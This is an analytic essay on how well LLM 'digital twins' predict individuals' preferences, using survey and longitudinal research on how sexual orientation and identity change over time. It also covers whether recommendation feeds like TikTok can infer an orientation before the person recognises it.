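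The full profile did raise the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the differences between people. Even the model that saw only the question reached 0.080. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, explains that this happened because some participants saw different versions of a question.

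The twins were not much better at predicting people's average answer. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average, so a researcher could estimate the human mean about as well by asking ten people.

### Why a twin can be accurate and still miss the individual

Suppose five people rate how much they want children on a scale from 1 to 7, and answer 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. A twin that predicts 6 for everyone is right three times and one point off twice. The average error is 0.4 points, so accuracy is 1 − 0.4/6, or 0.93. But since the twin gives everyone the same answer, its predictions don't show who wants children most, and the researchers would record its correlation as zero.

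Correlation can also improve while accuracy barely changes. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Both sets are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. In their actual results for the question about lacking control, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

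For a yes-or-no question, accuracy on this measure is the share of answers that are right. Predicting "no female partner" for everyone would again score very well, but the correlation would be zero.

Language models are good at predicting the answer most people would give. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans with pairs of written life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and hardship at work, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model had no information about any individual participant, yet its choice predicted a participant's choice better than another participant's choice did.

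Part of the reason may be that predicting the majority's choice is right more often than two people agree. If 70% of people prefer one story, two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but always naming the majority's choice will be right 70% of the time and wrong for everyone in the other 30%. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the majority's choice in roughly 86% to 92% of pairs. That is an impressive result about people in general, but they say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

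### Five ways the twins went wrong

Peng and colleagues call the first distortion insufficient individuation, meaning that twins differ from each other less than people do. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%). On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the model's answer without personal information than to the answer of the human it represented. The average differences were 0.175 and 0.252, respectively, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

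Stereotyping is a closely related problem. The twins' answers were only 0.132 away from those of twins built from demographics alone, so adding people's hundreds of other answers made rather little difference. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's news release, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman would, not as the individual woman would.

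The twins were also more accurate for some people than others, which the researchers call representation bias. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The 14 demographic facts didn't include sexual orientation, so this breakdown couldn't show whether twins are less accurate for gay or bisexual people.

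The ideological bias the researchers describe includes a more trusting view of other people and a friendlier view of technology. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their humans' answers, and rated online ad targeting as less intrusive. A developer who asked a twin whether its human would be happy to have an AI choose her dates might well therefore get too positive an answer.

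The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer, and they did not show some well-documented human quirks, such as the tendency to favour the middle option of three. They strongly tended to stick with a default in a famous experiment but not in an unpublished one, presumably because the model's training data described the famous one.

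The twins' answers correlated less with people's answers when some answers were more socially acceptable than others, and the twins seemed to lean towards the acceptable ones. Questions about same-sex attraction often have such answers, so the twin of a woman who is unsure about her attractions may be more conventional than she is.

### How the typical answer wins

Peng and colleagues describe the lack of variation in terms of Bayes' rule. The model starts with an expectation about how people answer, and the profile then moves that expectation towards the individual, but not far enough. A simple version is

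$$\text{guess} = m + w\,(e - m)$$

where *m* is the typical answer for people like her, *e* is the answer her own record points to, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the record gets.

Suppose a twin answers for Ruth at 25 when asked to rate her interest in dating women from 1 to 7. Women who, like Ruth, call themselves straight average 1.5, something in her record points to 4, and the twin gives that record a weight *w* of 0.2. The twin's guess is 1.5 + 0.2 × (4 − 1.5), or 2. If a dating proxy shows women only to users for whom the guess is 3 or more, it won't show any to Ruth. It also won't show any to the other women in her group, whatever their profiles contain, because even a record that pointed to 7 would give a guess of only 2.6.

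The pull towards the typical is sometimes reasonable. When evidence about an individual is weak, the best single guess is usually close to the average, so a good forecaster's guesses will vary less than the answers themselves. At a correlation of 0.2, the best forecasts of this simple kind would vary only a fifth as much as the answers. A careful forecaster with little to go on would also give answers closer to the generic model's than to the person's. So neither the narrow spread of the twins' answers nor their closeness to the generic model shows by itself that the model used the profiles badly.

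A proxy goes wrong when it uses a cautious guess as a filter. A guess of 2 can mean that nobody like Ruth is interested in women, or that most are not and a few are very interested. The proxy should act differently in these two cases, but it can't tell them apart from a single number. If it kept the whole range of likely answers, it could at least leave a small share of its introductions open to women.

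### Do newer models or better profiles help?

None of the alternatives that Peng and colleagues tried clearly beat GPT-4.1, though it is now an old model. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini (the preprint mentions Gemini 3 Pro) and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the dataset. GPT-4.1 did best with a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752.

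*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports similar results on the same dataset. It scored each twin separately against the person's answers in two survey waves. The small model GPT-5.4 nano read each person's full answers, and no alternative that read the same answers beat it in both waves.

The profile itself seems to be a large part of the problem. Peng and colleagues compared their twins with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that doesn't use a language model. Unlike the twins, XGBoost was trained on other people's answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650 people in the training data, and the same 500 answers about each of them, its correlation stayed below 0.29. XGBoost didn't do much better than the twins despite its advantage, so the 500 answers probably contain little information about how a person will answer an unrelated question.

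Reorganising the profile might help somewhat. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's answers into background, ways of deciding, and preferences, and compares this with giving the model the raw answers. It notes that in an earlier test on Twin-2K-500, a summary of the person did worse than the full set of answers. But Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth the length of the full answers did almost as well. Rearranging a profile can't add information the person never gave. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

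An AI proxy may have better data than a survey provides, such as years of messages or purchase records. Its task is also easier when its next decision closely resembles earlier ones, as in the gambling experiment, where two past choices were sometimes enough. The mega-study tested a harder task, answering new questions on new subjects. That seems the better comparison for undiscovered preferences, because a person has by definition left no clear record of them.

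### What a two-week retest leaves out

Suppose researchers build Ruth's twin when she is 25, and ask her about her orientation then and again two weeks later. She says "straight" both times. A twin that says "straight" gets full marks, and a twin that says she might be interested in women loses marks, whichever of the four explanations of her later life is true. If she is hiding an attraction, the twin that guessed it is marked wrong because she gave her public answer. If she hasn't noticed the attraction, she answers honestly and that twin is still marked wrong. If the preference is untried or unformed, it is very unlikely to emerge within two weeks.

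A twin therefore scores well by reproducing Ruth's present view of herself. That's the right goal for a pollster who wants to know what Ruth would say today, but the score doesn't show whether the twin can represent a preference she has yet to discover.

Dividing by the person's own consistency can also discard evidence of an unrecognised preference. Suppose Ruth ticks "only men" the first time and "mostly men" the second. The method treats this as unreliability and lowers the standard that her twin has to meet. She may simply have been careless, but the change could be an early sign of a preference she hasn't recognised, which a proxy would need to detect.

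Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency also makes weak predictions look better. In the first test of Twin-2K-500, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of people's own consistency, so that consistency must have been about 82%. If people were equally consistent on the new questions in the mega-study, the twins' normalised score would be about 91%, while random answers would score 77%.

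### Tests over longer periods

A better test would build the twin at one date and compare it with the same person's answers years later. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closest in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households, and built models of people from answers given before 2023. The models then predicted the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024, with samples of 500 people.

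On the panel's core questionnaires, which cover subjects such as health, family, religion and personality, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's 2023 answers when it saw only the questions. It matched 50.7% with 34 background facts about each person, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of their past answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. Together, the information about each person raised the match rate by about five percentage points. The best combination, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6%. The sample favoured people who had answered more questions, so a typical panel member might be harder to predict.

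The models reproduced the whole group's pattern of answers better than they predicted each person's answers. Jia and colleagues also clustered people by their answers, and the models' answers almost never produced the same clusters. Predictions were best for questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst for subjective questions and rare answers. A woman who calls herself straight and later has a female partner would be one of the rare cases.

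The study can't show how well a twin predicts someone who changes. The models predicted answers to the core questionnaires using only people's earlier answers to one-off surveys on other subjects, not their last answers to the same questions. A wrong prediction might mean that the person had changed their mind since last answering the question, or that the model would have been wrong even before then.

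Other researchers have tried giving the twin information about what has happened in the meantime. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used a panel that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021, and gave twins the date of the survey and news of the pandemic. Such cues might help predict opinions that shift for everyone at once, but they don't cover events in one person's life, such as starting to work beside someone she will fall in love with.

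Researchers who want to know whether a twin can anticipate change would have to compare its accuracy with that of simply repeating each person's old answer, and report results separately for the people who changed. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people give a different answer about their orientation some years later. Repeating everyone's old answer is right 94% of the time. A twin that correctly predicts 20 of the 60 changes, but wrongly predicts a change for 40 other people, is right only 92% of the time, even though it identifies some of the people who changed and repeating old answers identifies none. No published test of twins seems to have done this analysis for sexual orientation.

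### The case for twins, and the trouble with the word

Despite these results, there is a reasonable case for twins because they can answer a question nobody has asked before, while XGBoost first needs human answers to it. Measured by correlation, the twins in the mega-study did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people's answers to the same question, so a researcher could get a rough ranking of people without running a survey. Interviews may also capture information that questionnaires miss. Joon Sung Park, who led the interview study, told Stanford HAI that interviews include people's idiosyncrasies, so the models rely less often on generalisations about race.

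Peng and colleagues suggest that "comparative profiles" would be a better description of twins. They also think twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies, because they have more knowledge and more consistent reasoning than the people they are based on. A weak ranking might be good enough for a dating service to decide which users to ask whether they would like to see women as well as men, but it is far too weak for the service to answer for them.

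The word "twin" suggests much more than that. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, a peer-reviewed paper, argues that the term misdescribes these systems.

 

Engineers use the term "digital twin" for a computer model that precisely mirrors a physical system. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026) warns that applying the term to personalised language models makes them seem scientifically precise. The paper considers a behaviourist, a representational and a phenomenal reading of the term. Roughly, these require a twin to act as the person does, to contain an accurate model of her, or to share her experience. The paper concludes that current systems meet none of these requirements, and that the name encourages misplaced trust among vulnerable people, such as grieving families.

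A proxy could choose well for Ruth without sharing her experience, so the phenomenal reading matters least here. The behaviourist reading matters most, and researchers can test it. The mega-study suggests that today's digital twins fail that test even for preferences people already know they have.

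## How often sexual orientation and identity change after a profile is stored

Even if a digital twin copied Ruth perfectly at 25, she might answer questions about her sexuality differently at 32. How likely that is depends on her age, the label she starts with, and whether she is asked about her label or her attractions.

The clearest figures for adults come from HILDA, a nationally representative Australian household survey. In 2012, 2016 and 2020, participants chose the category that best described how they thought of themselves. *Gender, Heteronormative Attitudes, and Sexual Identity Stability and Change* (Campbell and Silva, 2025) compared each person's answers four years apart. Between 2012 and 2016, 330 of 10,249 people (3.2%) changed their label, and between 2016 and 2020, 430 of 10,561 did (4.1%). These rates varied widely by label.

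| Label at the start | Kept it, 2012–16 | Kept it, 2016–20 | Moved to straight, 2012–16 | Moved to straight, 2016–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98.2% | 97.8% | – | – |
| Gay or lesbian | 93.5% | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Bisexual | 46.5% | 56.3% | 39.4% | 29.5% |
| Other | 25.5% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 46.5% |
| Unsure | 33.9% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 40.0% |

The last two rows describe only 51 to 85 people each, so their figures are rough. Only 26 of the 760 changes were directly between straight and gay or lesbian. The other 734 began or ended with "bisexual", "other" or "unsure".

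### A rule that is right for 96.8% of people

An assistant that stored these people's labels in 2012 and still used them in 2016 would be right about 9,919 of the 10,249, or 96.8%. Its overall accuracy would be high even though it would be wrong about all 330 people whose labels had changed and whose profiles needed updating.

Most of that accuracy doesn't require a profile. A rule that labeled all 10,249 people straight would have been right for 95.7% of them in 2016. Using the stored labels raises accuracy by about one percentage point, but that gain matters a great deal to the gay and lesbian people, whom the simpler rule always mislabels.

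Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of people whose two answers match, and *p_e* is the share that would match by chance, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the Australian data *p_o* is 0.968 and *p_e* is 0.922, so kappa is about 0.59, which is respectable but much less impressive than the raw agreement of 96.8%.

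Only 1.8% of the people who called themselves straight in 2012 used another label in 2016, but those who did made up 174 of the 437 people who did not call themselves straight that year. An assistant that still relied on the 2012 labels would have misclassified two in five of those 437 people as straight, and about half of those who were bisexual by then.

At 25, Ruth is more likely to change her label than the average person in the sample, who was about 50. Among straight women, the odds of moving to another label fell by about 4% with each year of age, so a 25-year-old's odds are nearly three times those of a 50-year-old.

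Every straight person who started living with a same-sex partner had changed their label by the next survey, though there were only seven of them. An assistant would hardly need to predict the change by then, since it could see who the person was living with.

### Longer gaps and younger people

Many profiles will last longer than four years. *Population Trends and Individual Fluidity of Sexual Identity Among Stockholm County Residents* (Zhang, Tynelius and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15.7% of a group that joined the study in 2010 had changed label at least once by 2021. This is well above what the Australian figures suggest. The longer gap explains some of the difference, and the use of statistical estimates to fill in skipped answers may explain some too. About half of the Stockholm residents who called themselves bisexual in 2021 had called themselves heterosexual in 2010, which closely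 matches the Australian finding.

Teenagers who are not straight change labels much faster. Srivastava, Hall and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans aged 14 to 17 every six months for *Sexual identity fluidity, identity management stress, and depression among sexual minority adolescents*. Over 18 months, 401 of 992 (40%) changed label at least once, including 47% of girls and 27% of boys, and 17% changed at least twice. Of those who started as gay, 14% changed label at least once, compared with 36% of those who started as bisexual and all 16 who started as questioning.

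This figure isn't directly comparable to the Australian 3% to 4%. The researchers recruited through social media and included only teenagers who reported some non-heterosexual attraction, so the figure leaves out the large group whose labels rarely change. They also asked an open-ended question, so a teenager who wrote "bisexual" in spring and "pansexual" in autumn counted as having changed. That change may not affect whether a proxy shows someone men, women or both.

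The teenagers who later changed label had also shown more doubt at the start. On average, they agreed with 39% of three statements about stress over their identity, compared with 25% for those who kept their label. One of the statements was that they were questioning how to label their orientation. A profile that records "bisexual, I think, but I'm not sure" as "bisexual" therefore omits modest evidence that the label may change.

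People can change their label while their attractions stay the same, so it helps to ask about attraction itself. Claesdotter-Knutsson, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Sexual and Gender Minorities in a Swedish Adolescent Community Population*, asked teenagers at 14, 15 and 17 how strongly they felt attracted to each sex. They grouped the answers as attraction to the other sex only, the same sex only, both, or neither. Between 15 and 17, 78% of girls and 81% of boys stayed in the same group. For boys, agreement beyond chance was low (kappa = 0.21), because most reported attraction only to girls at both ages, and about three-quarters would have stayed in the same group by chance.

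Surprisingly, only 3 of the 17 girls and 5 of the 17 boys who reported attraction only to their own sex at 15 still did at 17. But a few careless answers could produce a result like this in such a small group. About 270 boys reported attraction only to girls at 15. If another 2% like them had ticked the boxes the wrong way round, five or six straight boys would have been counted in the same-sex-only group and appeared to turn straight by 17.

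Claesdotter-Knutsson and colleagues think the changes are mostly real, since the same teenagers answered consistently about other sensitive matters such as abuse and drug use. This consistency is some evidence that they answered honestly, but weaker evidence that they understood the question at 15. *The Dubious Assessment of Gay, Lesbian, and Bisexual Adolescents of Add Health* (2014), by Ritch Savin-Williams and Kara Joyner, had earlier raised similar doubts about a large American survey. Results for the larger groups are more reliable. Among girls who reported attraction only to boys at 15, 28 (9%) reported attraction to both sexes at 17.

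Gender identity can change too, and a profile needs a separate entry for it. The Trans Youth Project has followed more than 900 young people in North America from an average age of 8 to an average age of 14. They include 317 transgender children who were living as their gender by age 12 with their parents' support, and two comparison groups who were cisgender (their gender identity matched their sex at birth) when they joined the study. *Stability and Change in Gender Identity and Sexual Orientation* (deMayo, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% kept the same gender identity throughout, and that the transgender children were no more likely to change than the others. Of those who began as cisgender, 11.9% no longer identified that way at their latest report. Sexual orientation changed for more than a third of the young people, so it was less stable than gender identity in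 this sample. The families were better off than average and many had a transgender child, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

A change in gender identity can make an orientation label wrong even if attraction stays the same. Someone attracted to women who comes to identify as a man may go from "lesbian" to "straight". Some people also report that their attraction itself changed. In *Transgender Transitioning and Change of Self-Reported Sexual Orientation*, Auer, Fuss and colleagues (2014) asked 115 transgender adults at a Munich clinic whether they were attracted to men, women, both or neither, and whether this had ever changed. Of these, 23 of the 70 trans women and 10 of the 45 trans men said it had, though they were recalling it years later.

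The best-known long-term study is Lisa Diamond's. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, a 2026 review, reports that she interviewed about 80 women every two to three years for a decade, and that two-thirds changed their identity, some more than once. Some changes were abrupt and followed a particular event, such as a kiss or a women's studies course. All the women called themselves lesbian or bisexual or used no label when the study began, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for women like Ruth, who start out straight.

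### Four reasons a label can change

These rates don't show why a label changed. Ruth may have been attracted to women at 25 and recognised it only later, or her attractions may have changed. She may have known all along and waited until she felt safe telling anyone. Or she may have found a word that suited her better, with no change in her feelings or openness. In that last case, asking whom she found attractive might have given a proxy enough information.

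Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson tested for withheld answers in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (2017) by varying how private a survey was. They gave some people a list of harmless statements and asked only how many were true of them. Other people got the same list with a statement about not being heterosexual added. Nobody had to reveal which statements applied, but the difference between the groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share who are not heterosexual. That estimate was 65% higher than the share who said so when asked directly. The online volunteers did not represent the country, but the result suggests that many profiles marked "straight" belong to people who withheld their orientation.

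Evidence about safety over time is harder to interpret. Campbell and Silva cite research in which American women were more likely to move from a heterosexual label to another one if their state recognised same-sex couples. Recognition may have made it safer to answer honestly, but it may also have prompted some women to think about their attractions for the first time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the social climate in Sweden has been accepting and fairly stable since 2010, so they attribute the rise in bisexual labels among young adults to their getting older. That may be right for Stockholm as a whole, but Ruth's parents could still be intolerant.

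Social pressure can also push people back towards "straight". Among Australian women who were not straight, each extra point on a seven-point scale of conventional views about family raised the odds of a move to straight by 43%. For men, the predictor was opposition to equal rights for same-sex couples. Campbell and Silva had no data on attraction, so they can't tell whether these people had stopped feeling attracted to their own sex or only stopped using the label. An assistant that replaces "bisexual" with "straight" and discards the old entry would assume that the attraction had gone.

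New vocabulary can affect how much change a survey records, whether it uses a fixed list or an open question. *Mainly heterosexual, bisexual, or other?*, a paper on how health surveys measure orientation, points out that identity categories are specific to a time and place, and that a fixed list may capture only the closest match to how someone would describe themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as mostly straight has no such option in the Australian survey. She might tick "straight" in 2012 and "bisexual" in 2016 without having changed. An open question avoids this problem but counts every new word as a change, as it did with the American teenagers.

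Late recognition and changed attraction are the hardest to tell apart, even with good data. Suppose a survey asks Ruth how attracted she is to women, and she answers "not at all" at 25 and "strongly" at 32. Both explanations fit her answers, and her memory at 32 of how she felt at 25 is poor evidence. Only something recorded when she was 25 could help, such as which posts she lingered over in a recommendation feed.

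### Stable orientation and fluidity

These explanations rest on different views of what an orientation is. Some researchers regard it as a disposition that forms early and lasts, so that what changes later is what people notice, say or have the chance to do. Others think attraction itself can shift with relationships and circumstances, especially in women.

The stable view can explain some changes in how people label themselves. A woman with a steady attraction to both sexes might call herself straight while she lives with a man and bisexual after they separate. Her label would change even though her attractions had not. This fits the Australian pattern, in which most changes involve the labels bisexual, other or unsure. It also fits some of Diamond's own results. In *Female Bisexuality From Adolescence to Adulthood* (2008), she reported that the overall balance of bisexual women's attractions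 stayed stable over the ten years, although it varied between interviews, and that few of these women ended up calling themselves lesbian or heterosexual.

That last finding seems to conflict with the 30% to 39% of bisexual Australians who began identifying as straight within four years. The most likely reason is that the studies recruited different people. The women in Diamond's study had agreed to a decade of interviews about their sexuality, whereas the Australians were answering one question in a long questionnaire about jobs, health and family.

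The case for fluidity depends more on changes in attractions than on changes in labels. The Swedish teenagers reported different attractions at different ages, and random error would have to be rather large to explain all of the differences. Diamond accepts that people have orientations and describes fluidity as a further capacity, stronger in some people than others, to respond to a particular person or situation in a way their usual attractions would not predict. Ruth might be mainly attracted to men and have fallen in love with one woman.

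The two views then disagree more about what was true of Ruth at 25 than about Ruth at 32. If a disposition means only that she would have been attracted to some woman in some circumstances, almost any later attraction to a woman will count as proof that she had it, and no survey could refute the stable view. That view is testable only if a disposition means something narrower, such as a feeling she already had or a response that someone could have measured. The surveys do show that some people change labels, but that most straight adults do not.

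### Change over time is not change by effort

Some people's orientation changes, but this does not mean anyone can change it by trying. The best recent evidence comes from *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 315 current and former Latter-day Saints, nearly all of them attracted to their own sex, about their attractions in 2022 and again in 2024. Most earlier studies relied on people looking back and judging whether their efforts had worked. The team included religious and secular researchers with opposing politics, and publicly registered its questions and methods.

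In 2022, 43 of the participants were trying to reduce or eliminate their same-sex attractions or behaviour, or had stopped trying within the past year. Their methods could include prayer, avoidance, self-control or counselling. Over the next two years, their same-sex attraction rose by an average of 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, while that of the other participants fell by 0.03. The two groups did not differ significantly in this change, or in changes in attraction to the other sex, aversion or sexual behaviour.

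A study with so few people trying to change could miss a small effect, but the published averages and their spread make it unlikely that the efforts reduced same-sex attraction by more than about 0.2 points relative to the other group. By 2024, only 16 of the 43 were still trying or had stopped within the past year.

The people who had been trying were also more depressed two years later, averaging 7.8 out of 27, compared with 5.9 for the others. They had started out more depressed, so this does not prove that the efforts caused the difference. Only 57% of the original participants came back for the second survey, and results from one religious background may not hold for others. Still, Lefevor and colleagues give Ruth no reason to expect that asking her proxy to hide women would make her straight.

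### Why people can't set their own expiry date

A developer might ask users to choose how long each profile entry should last. Ruth at 25 would probably keep "straight" indefinitely. Psychologists have two explanations for why people give such answers.

For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared predictions with the reports of people a decade older, for example those of 25-year-olds with those of 35-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than those a decade older reported. In a smaller experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others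 would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The main weakness is that the predictions and the reports came from different people, and nobody followed the first group for ten years to check its predictions. The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality using an American study that had measured the same adults about a decade apart, and found more change in that study than their own participants predicted. But two imperfect measurements of a person will differ somewhat even if she has not changed, so that check may overstate real change. The researchers had no similar data on tastes.

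People can also predict no change, and then change, without having reasoned badly. Suppose everyone rates some taste at 5 out of 10, and in ten years half will rate it 4 and half 6, with no way to know who will go which way. The best single prediction for each person is still 5, even though everyone's rating will change by a point. A fairer test would ask people how likely they are to change, then track whether they do.

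Of the 9,870 Australians who called themselves straight in 2012, 98% still did so in 2016. A prediction in 2012 that they would still call themselves straight would have been sensible for all of them, including the 174 who no longer did. So if Ruth leaves her entry without an expiry date, that doesn't mean she is under an illusion.

George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin offered a different explanation in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They argued that people understand roughly how their tastes will change but let their present feelings weigh too heavily on the forecast:

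$$\text{predicted enjoyment} = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s_{\text{future}}) + \alpha\,u(c, s_{\text{now}})$$

Here *u(c, s)* is how much a person enjoys option *c* in state *s*, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. Their evidence included an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who had office workers in Amsterdam choose a snack to eat a week later. Among workers who would get the snack late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten.

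Suppose Ruth would rate a date with a woman at 1 out of 7 when she is 25 and at 6 when she is 32. With *α* at 0.8, at 25 she would predict a future rating of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. Even this overstates her foresight. The office workers had been hungry many times and knew they would be again, but Ruth has never been in the state she would need to imagine and has no reason to expect it. Lack of information therefore probably explains her forecast better than projection bias does.

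A developer could instead set the dates from population figures, rechecking the least stable labels most often. About half of the Australians who identified as bisexual had changed their label within four years, compared with only 2% of those who identified as straight. But there are so many straight people that they accounted for 53% of all the changes in both intervals. A service that asked only its bisexual and unsure users whether anything had changed would miss more than half of the people whose profiles had become wrong, including Ruth.

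## Whether behavioural data can reveal an orientation before the person recognises it

Behavioural data might reveal an orientation that a person hasn't yet recognised, because attraction can affect what people look at before they have a word for it. Asking users whether anything has changed would not reveal a change they hadn't noticed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said at Stanford University in 2019 that he had not realised he was gay until he was 21. According to Fortune's *Know thyself* (2019), he thought an AI system could have worked it out sooner.

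Harari gave more detail on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*). He said an algorithm could have told him at 14 or 15 that he was gay, because whenever he saw a good-looking boy and girl walking together, his attention went straight to the boy. He did not make the connection himself. He had grown up in a small, very homophobic Israeli town where people thought of gay men as either sinners or sick, and he didn't want to be either. He says he "knew and didn't know at the same time", and that he was hiding it from himself rather than knowingly keeping a secret.

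If that is right, Harari's preference was unrecognised, the kind a machine is most likely to detect. His attraction already affected where he looked, so a record of his gaze would have contained evidence that his honest answers did not. A digital twin built from those answers would only have repeated them.

But nobody recorded where Harari looked, and he picked out this clue after he knew he was gay. Another boy might look at handsome boys because he envies them or wants to dress like them. To judge how well the clue would have predicted Harari's orientation when he was 14, we would need to know how often straight boys look at handsome boys too.

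Laboratory evidence suggests that such clues work better for men than for women. For *The Eyes Have It* (2012), Gerulf Rieger and Ritch Savin-Williams measured how much the pupils of 325 people widened in response to erotic material showing men or women. The responses generally matched the orientation people reported. Among men, strong responses to both sexes were most common in those who called themselves bisexual, but among women they were most common in those who called themselves straight. A machine that applied Harari's reasoning to women would therefore flag many who call themselves straight. Some of them might be bisexual without knowing it, but the experiment couldn't show that.

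Many TikTok users describe something close to what Harari imagined. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* lists articles with titles such as "TikTok's Algorithms Knew I Was Bi Before I Did". It also describes a short song that the singer Sarah Barrios posted in 2021, which ends with the line "TikTok made me gay". The song drew more than 5,000 comments, most of them agreeing. If even some of these people are right, an app detected their orientation without asking them about it.

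### How a feed can respond without a label

TikTok keeps its algorithm secret, but the general idea is to keep people watching by estimating which videos each person is likely to watch. When someone finishes a video, likes it or follows its creator, similar videos become more likely to appear. Two videos can count as similar just because the same people tended to watch both.

Suppose that Ruth, at 25, watches several videos of two women converting a van, all to the end. Other people who finished these videos also watched dating stories by queer women, so the software adds a few of those to her feed. She watches them too, and after some weeks they make up much of what she sees. The software can do this without a record of her orientation or even the word "lesbian". Her viewing could mean that she is attracted to the women, or that she likes vans and funny stories.

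Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, measured how closely feeds follow users' behaviour. They examined the first 1,000 videos in the donated histories of 220 users. A video counted as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one that the user had recently liked or watched in full. After allowing for chance matches, they estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos followed the user's interests. Many of the others seemed intended to test whether the user might like something new.

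This gives a feed an advantage over Ruth's dating app, which showed her only men. A feed that keeps introducing new subjects will sometimes show her queer women, whatever her profile says, and can record how she responds.

The most personalised quarter of users had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. They also got 30% of their videos from creators they followed, compared with 2%. Viewing time differed less, with the most personalised quarter watching 93% of a video's length on average, compared with 84%. These comparisons are a bit circular, because Vombatkere and colleagues used likes and follows to decide which videos counted as personalised.

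For an unrecognised preference, viewing time probably matters more than these figures suggest. Someone who hasn't admitted to herself that she feels an attraction may never like a video about it or follow the video's creator, but she may still watch to the end. Vombatkere and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used more than 100 automated accounts and found that viewing time alone could strongly affect what a feed showed. Viewing time is also the most ambiguous signal, since people also watch videos that annoy or puzzle them.

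Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, analysed 2.65 million videos from donated TikTok histories and observed 68 people as they browsed. They found that recommendations did not reflect what a person had just done, although many users believe they do. So if Ruth lingers on a video of a female couple and then sees another, the second may have nothing to do with her lingering.

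Masood and colleagues also built their own model, which predicted with 70% accuracy whether someone would watch more than 10% of a video. A feed gets the result within seconds, and its predictions can improve with every swipe. It never gets that feedback about Ruth's orientation, so it can't correct its errors about it.

Heggestad's main criticism is that the software only puts together videos likely to appeal to a person, and does not predict that she is queer. In his account, the user sees queer videos and infers that the app thinks she wants them, and therefore that it thinks she is gay. He argues that the writers who say TikTok made them gay leave out their own part in watching the videos, finding meaning in them and deciding that the description fitted.

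That account of how a feed works seems right, but it doesn't refute Harari's claim. A thermometer helps to detect a fever without having any concept of illness. If queer videos filled the feeds of people with unrecognised attractions much more often than other people's feeds, the feed would contain evidence about orientation, whatever its designers intended. Whether that happens is a quantitative question that can't be settled by interviews.

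### What the interviews found

In the best-known recent study, Justin Ellis, a legal scholar at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and his colleagues interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60. They coined the term "algorithmic outing" for cases in which a platform infers someone's LGBTQ+ identity and makes it visible through the content it recommends. Several participants said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did, according to the University of Newcastle's *'Outed' by the algorithm*. Some found this validating, others confronting or even frightening.

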